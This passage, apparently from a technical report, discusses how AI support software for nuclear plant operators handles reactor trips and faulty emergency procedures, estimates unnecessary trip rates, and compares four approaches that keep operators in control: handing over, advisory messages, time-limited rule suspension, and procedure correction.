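| Pause a rapid cooldown | It protects the reactor vessel | The system doing the cooling is the only one left | Another way to remove heat is working |

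If a condition is not met, the software should send the proposal to the operator instead of just refusing it. For example, when main feedwater has also failed, the crew may need to trip the reactor even though no auxiliary feedwater is available. None of these conditions should apply to the operator's own trip switch or to the protection system.

An AI with unlimited authority to trip the reactor could also use it too often. There are 525,600 minutes in a year. If the AI considers a trip once a minute and is wrong one time in a million, it causes an average of

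525,600 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5

unnecessary trips a year. American plants average fewer than one unplanned trip a year from all causes, so even this very accurate AI would make a noticeable difference. Where there is a crew, it is better for the AI to recommend the trip prominently and let an operator carry it out. A reactor without one may have to accept some unnecessary trips.

### Four ways to deal with a rule that does not fit

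In the simulator case, crews had just restored feedwater, and the procedure required an action that would cut it off again. This makes the case a good test of the possible replies.

The simplest answer is for the check to refuse any action it cannot justify and hand the problem to the operator. This was the right response in the four *OperAItor* cases where no single action would work. It would protect the plant if the AI proposed something outside the procedure, but here the harmful action is part of the procedure. The check will hand over only if its forecast predicts the loss of feedwater or if engineers have marked the step as requiring judgement. Handing over should remain the default, but it is not a complete answer to faulty procedures.

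Alternatively, the AI could give advice that goes beyond the procedure but have no means of acting on it. The message might read, "Outside procedure: this step is predicted to cut off feedwater. Senior operator to decide whether to hold it." There should be no button for carrying out the suggestion. This takes little effort and would have helped with both errors a strict check would make, but crews may stop noticing the "Outside procedure" label if it appears often. The AI should therefore use it only when a specific prediction or reading conflicts with the step.

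A third possibility is to let a named person suspend a rule. This is useful mainly when the AI carries out actions, because a crew that only receives advice can do something else. The suspension should cover one rule and one piece of equipment for a fixed time. For instance, a senior operator might suspend the procedure-step test for one feedwater valve for 15 minutes. All other tests would still apply, and nobody could use the suspension to disable an interlock or the protection system. If the rule comes from the licence, whoever suspends it must also meet the requirements of section 50.54.

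The record should show who suspended the rule, when and why, and what the main readings were. When the suspension expires, the software should prompt the crew to decide what to do next, not reverse the valve automatically. Suspending the rule also takes time. If approval takes two of the ten minutes between alarm and trip, the crew may prefer to move the valve by hand.

People can also come to treat suspension as routine. If crews suspend the same rule in eight out of ten feedwater faults, the rule is probably wrong, and someone should use the record to correct it. A single suspension is weaker evidence, since the crew may have misread the situation.

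Correction under change control is the only one of the four that fixes the cause, but it comes too late for the crew that finds the problem. Engineers have to revise the written procedure, the graph and the AI's copy of the documents together. Until they finish, they can mark the step so that the software always sends it to the operator.

The simulator case also shows that engineers might find errors in procedures before an accident by reading the background documents. The background document for the emergency procedures already stated that some steps could undo the recovery of feedwater and that operators would have to use their judgement. An engineer who encoded only the steps would miss this, so the encoding should draw on the background documents as well.

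A correction can introduce a new error. The obvious fix, adding "skip this step if feedwater has just been restored", would work for a crew whose readings were falling only because the plant was cooling down. But some of the skipped steps start a safety system that replaces lost coolant, which the crew might need if a relief valve is leaking. Two crews in the simulator wrongly skipped such steps without software support, and a check with the new exception would not have flagged the mistake.
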